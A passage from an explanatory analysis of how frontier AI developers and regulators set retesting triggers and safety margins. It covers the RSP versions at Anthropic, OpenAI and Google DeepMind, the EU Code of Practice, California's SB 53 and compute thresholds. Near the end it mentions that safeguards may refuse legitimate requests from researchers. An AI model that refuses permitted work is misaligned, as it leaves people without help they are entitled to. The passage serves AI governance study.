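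They also lacked data on how enhancements combine. Two enhancements that each improve a model as much as five times more training computation would together match 25 times more if their benefits multiplied, but only five times more if they corrected the same failures. A sixfold safety margin would be enough in the second case but far too small in the first.

### Anthropic's vanished buffer

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, called for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts better algorithms. It required Anthropic to retest its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools.

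A single enhancement the testers missed could have used up that buffer, since several enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey had gains above 20.

Anthropic dropped the numerical buffer in October 2024. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic extended the retesting interval from three months to six because the shorter schedule had led to rushed work. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need numerical predictions later.

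Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding still triggered a new preliminary finding that a full test was due, even if the model itself was old. Testers had to consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts that a realistic attacker could use. They also had to forecast informally how much improvements in elicitation would raise the results before the next round of testing.

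A complete rewrite in February 2026 removed these rules. Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4 as current on December 2. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy has no specific standard for elicitation, and neither a new scaffold nor further post-training automatically triggers a retest. The next Risk Report would still cover an old model with a new scaffold, so a looser form of scheduled review remains.

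Anthropic no longer relies on smooth progress as it did in 2024. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that relevant capabilities could change suddenly with scale.

One threshold in the new policy does allow for future gains. Anthropic considers it crossed if it observes or expects AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is automating research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, Anthropic told investors it had reached this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on current ones. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already concluded that the company's July models plausibly crossed the early warning threshold,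 although METR agreed that their catastrophic risks were low.

An early warning is useful only if it leads to action, and Anthropic's commitment to act has weakened. Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It now commits to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its competitors have strong protections. The company argues that if careful companies pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

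### From fixed triggers to judgement

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also abandoned numerical triggers:

| Company | First rule for retesting | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold effective compute, or three months (2023) | Report every three to six months, plus an analysis of significantly more capable models (2026) |
| OpenAI | More than twofold effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | New or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold (2025) |
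| Google DeepMind | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance (2025) |

The older rules were crude, but they didn't require anyone to notice a gain first. Under the later rules, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly test whether a model has become more capable only if they already suspect it has. Their staff use the models every day and can easily run automatic tests, so they will probably notice large gains in programming. They are less likely to notice a gain in a dangerous skill that nobody at the company uses.

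OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model that reaches the High capability level, and also during development for one that reaches Critical. It covers significant changes to how people can use an existing model, including fine-tuning and major new features. OpenAI aims to test with the best scaffolds available and treats the result as a lower bound on capability, because scaffolds keep improving. The framework doesn't set a numerical safety margin.

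OpenAI defines its thresholds by what the whole system can do. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical level for cybersecurity because it could find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". OpenAI had earlier warned that Astra might be Critical, which let the company prepare stronger safeguards before more tests confirmed it.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would cover post-training, though OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that by November the company had introduced one review before a model moves from research to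 staff use and another before release. A scaffold built a year after release would not by itself trigger either review.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closest to the worked example. The company sets an alert threshold for each test, to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The 2025 versions also provide for testing with appropriate scaffolds, and for testing more often or lowering the threshold if progress makes the buffer between the threshold and the dangerous level too small. They leave the size of the buffer to the company.

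### The European code and the California law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the possibility of very widespread harm. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must include a safety margin when they decide which risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for weak elicitation during the assessment and for improvements after it, the same two factors that lowered the alert level above, but the Code doesn't specify a number for either.

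The Code is more specific about testing and requires evaluators to draw out a model's capabilities as fully as relevant attackers could, which may mean adjusting scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and run-time computation. A company must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the model's safety case no longer holds, for example because of further post-training, new tools or more run-time computation. It must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

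These are the clearest provisions for fixed-model gains in any of the documents, and they have already affected company practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out how the company meets the European and Californian rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will reconsider its European model reports at least every six months, and revise them if post-training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk.

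California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the developer. A company with over $500 million in annual revenue that trains frontier models must publish a safety framework and review it every year. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The company sets and explains its own criteria for what counts as a substantial modification. The law does not set a safety margin, a standard for elicitation or a schedule for retesting. If a company gives an unchanged model a much better scaffold, its own criteria determine whether it has to report again.

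### What a compute threshold misses

Both laws use training computation to decide which models to cover. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶. A new scaffold adds nothing to either total, and fine-tuning often adds very little. Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train and a developer fine-tunes it with another 1%. The total rises to 9.09 × 10²⁴, still below the European threshold. If the fine-tuning has a compute-equivalent gain of 5, the model performs like one trained with 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

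California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which helps the law cover models that developers improve with a lot of extra computation. But better methods can let developers build a strong model while staying below the threshold. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 reportedly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If that figure includes all their training, even a leading company's models can fall outside California's definition.

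Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support such rules. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended the rules that same year in *Training Compute Thresholds* as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Before a run starts, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use, and an outsider can check that figure more easily than a claim about capability. The threshold also spares thousands of small developers the cost of dangerous-capability tests.

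This defence works if the threshold is low enough and someone then tests the models above it. The European threshold would have to fall to 2 × 10²⁴ operations to cover models that could match a 10²⁵-operation model after a fivefold gain, and it would then apply to more developers. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its benchmark results.

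OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure based on pretraining loss, alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Perplexity would reflect improvements in pretraining methods that a measure of training computation misses, but not gains made on a fixed base model, such as the 22 points that separate GPT-4o and o3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index despite their nearly equal losses.

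### The case against large margins

A large margin makes the drawbacks of safeguards start sooner. If new models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, a company with a sevenfold margin would introduce safeguards about ten months earlier than one with no margin. During those months, it may refuse legitimate requests from security researchers or biologists, delay useful products and lose customers to less cautious competitors. Safeguards also use computation. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

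Most alarms will be false if jumps are rare. Suppose the 10-hour model has a one-in-ten chance of gaining sevenfold before the next test. A company that acts now will find nine times out of ten that it didn't need to. The precaution is still worthwhile if the harm it prevents is more than ten times as great as the burden it imposes. Extra monitoring can easily meet that condition, while a long halt to all development may not. Repeated false alarms can also make staff and regulators less willing to act on a real one.

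Safety margins become extreme when evaluators allow separately for every possible error. In the worked example, doubling the score for measurement error, doubling it again for weak elicitation and allowing for a sevenfold jump would lower the alert level from 40 hours to 1.4 hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's software tasks in 2025, and the same horizon on cyber tasks would have put it above that level. A rule that treats every recent model as dangerous doesn't help a company decide which ones need the most protection.

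More time for testing can replace part of the safety margin. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They include a mandatory pause of 60 to 90 days after a new frontier model is trained, according to РБК's *Глава Anthropic Дарио Амодеи назвал пять принципов для «ограничения скорости» самосовершенствования ИИ* (2026). Testers could use the pause to try more scaffolds and larger budgets, which would reduce the margin needed for weak elicitation. They would still need a margin for methods not yet invented.

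The margin can also depend on whether the company can reverse its decision. A small margin may be enough for a hosted model, but released weights need a margin large enough to cover everything people might later add to them.
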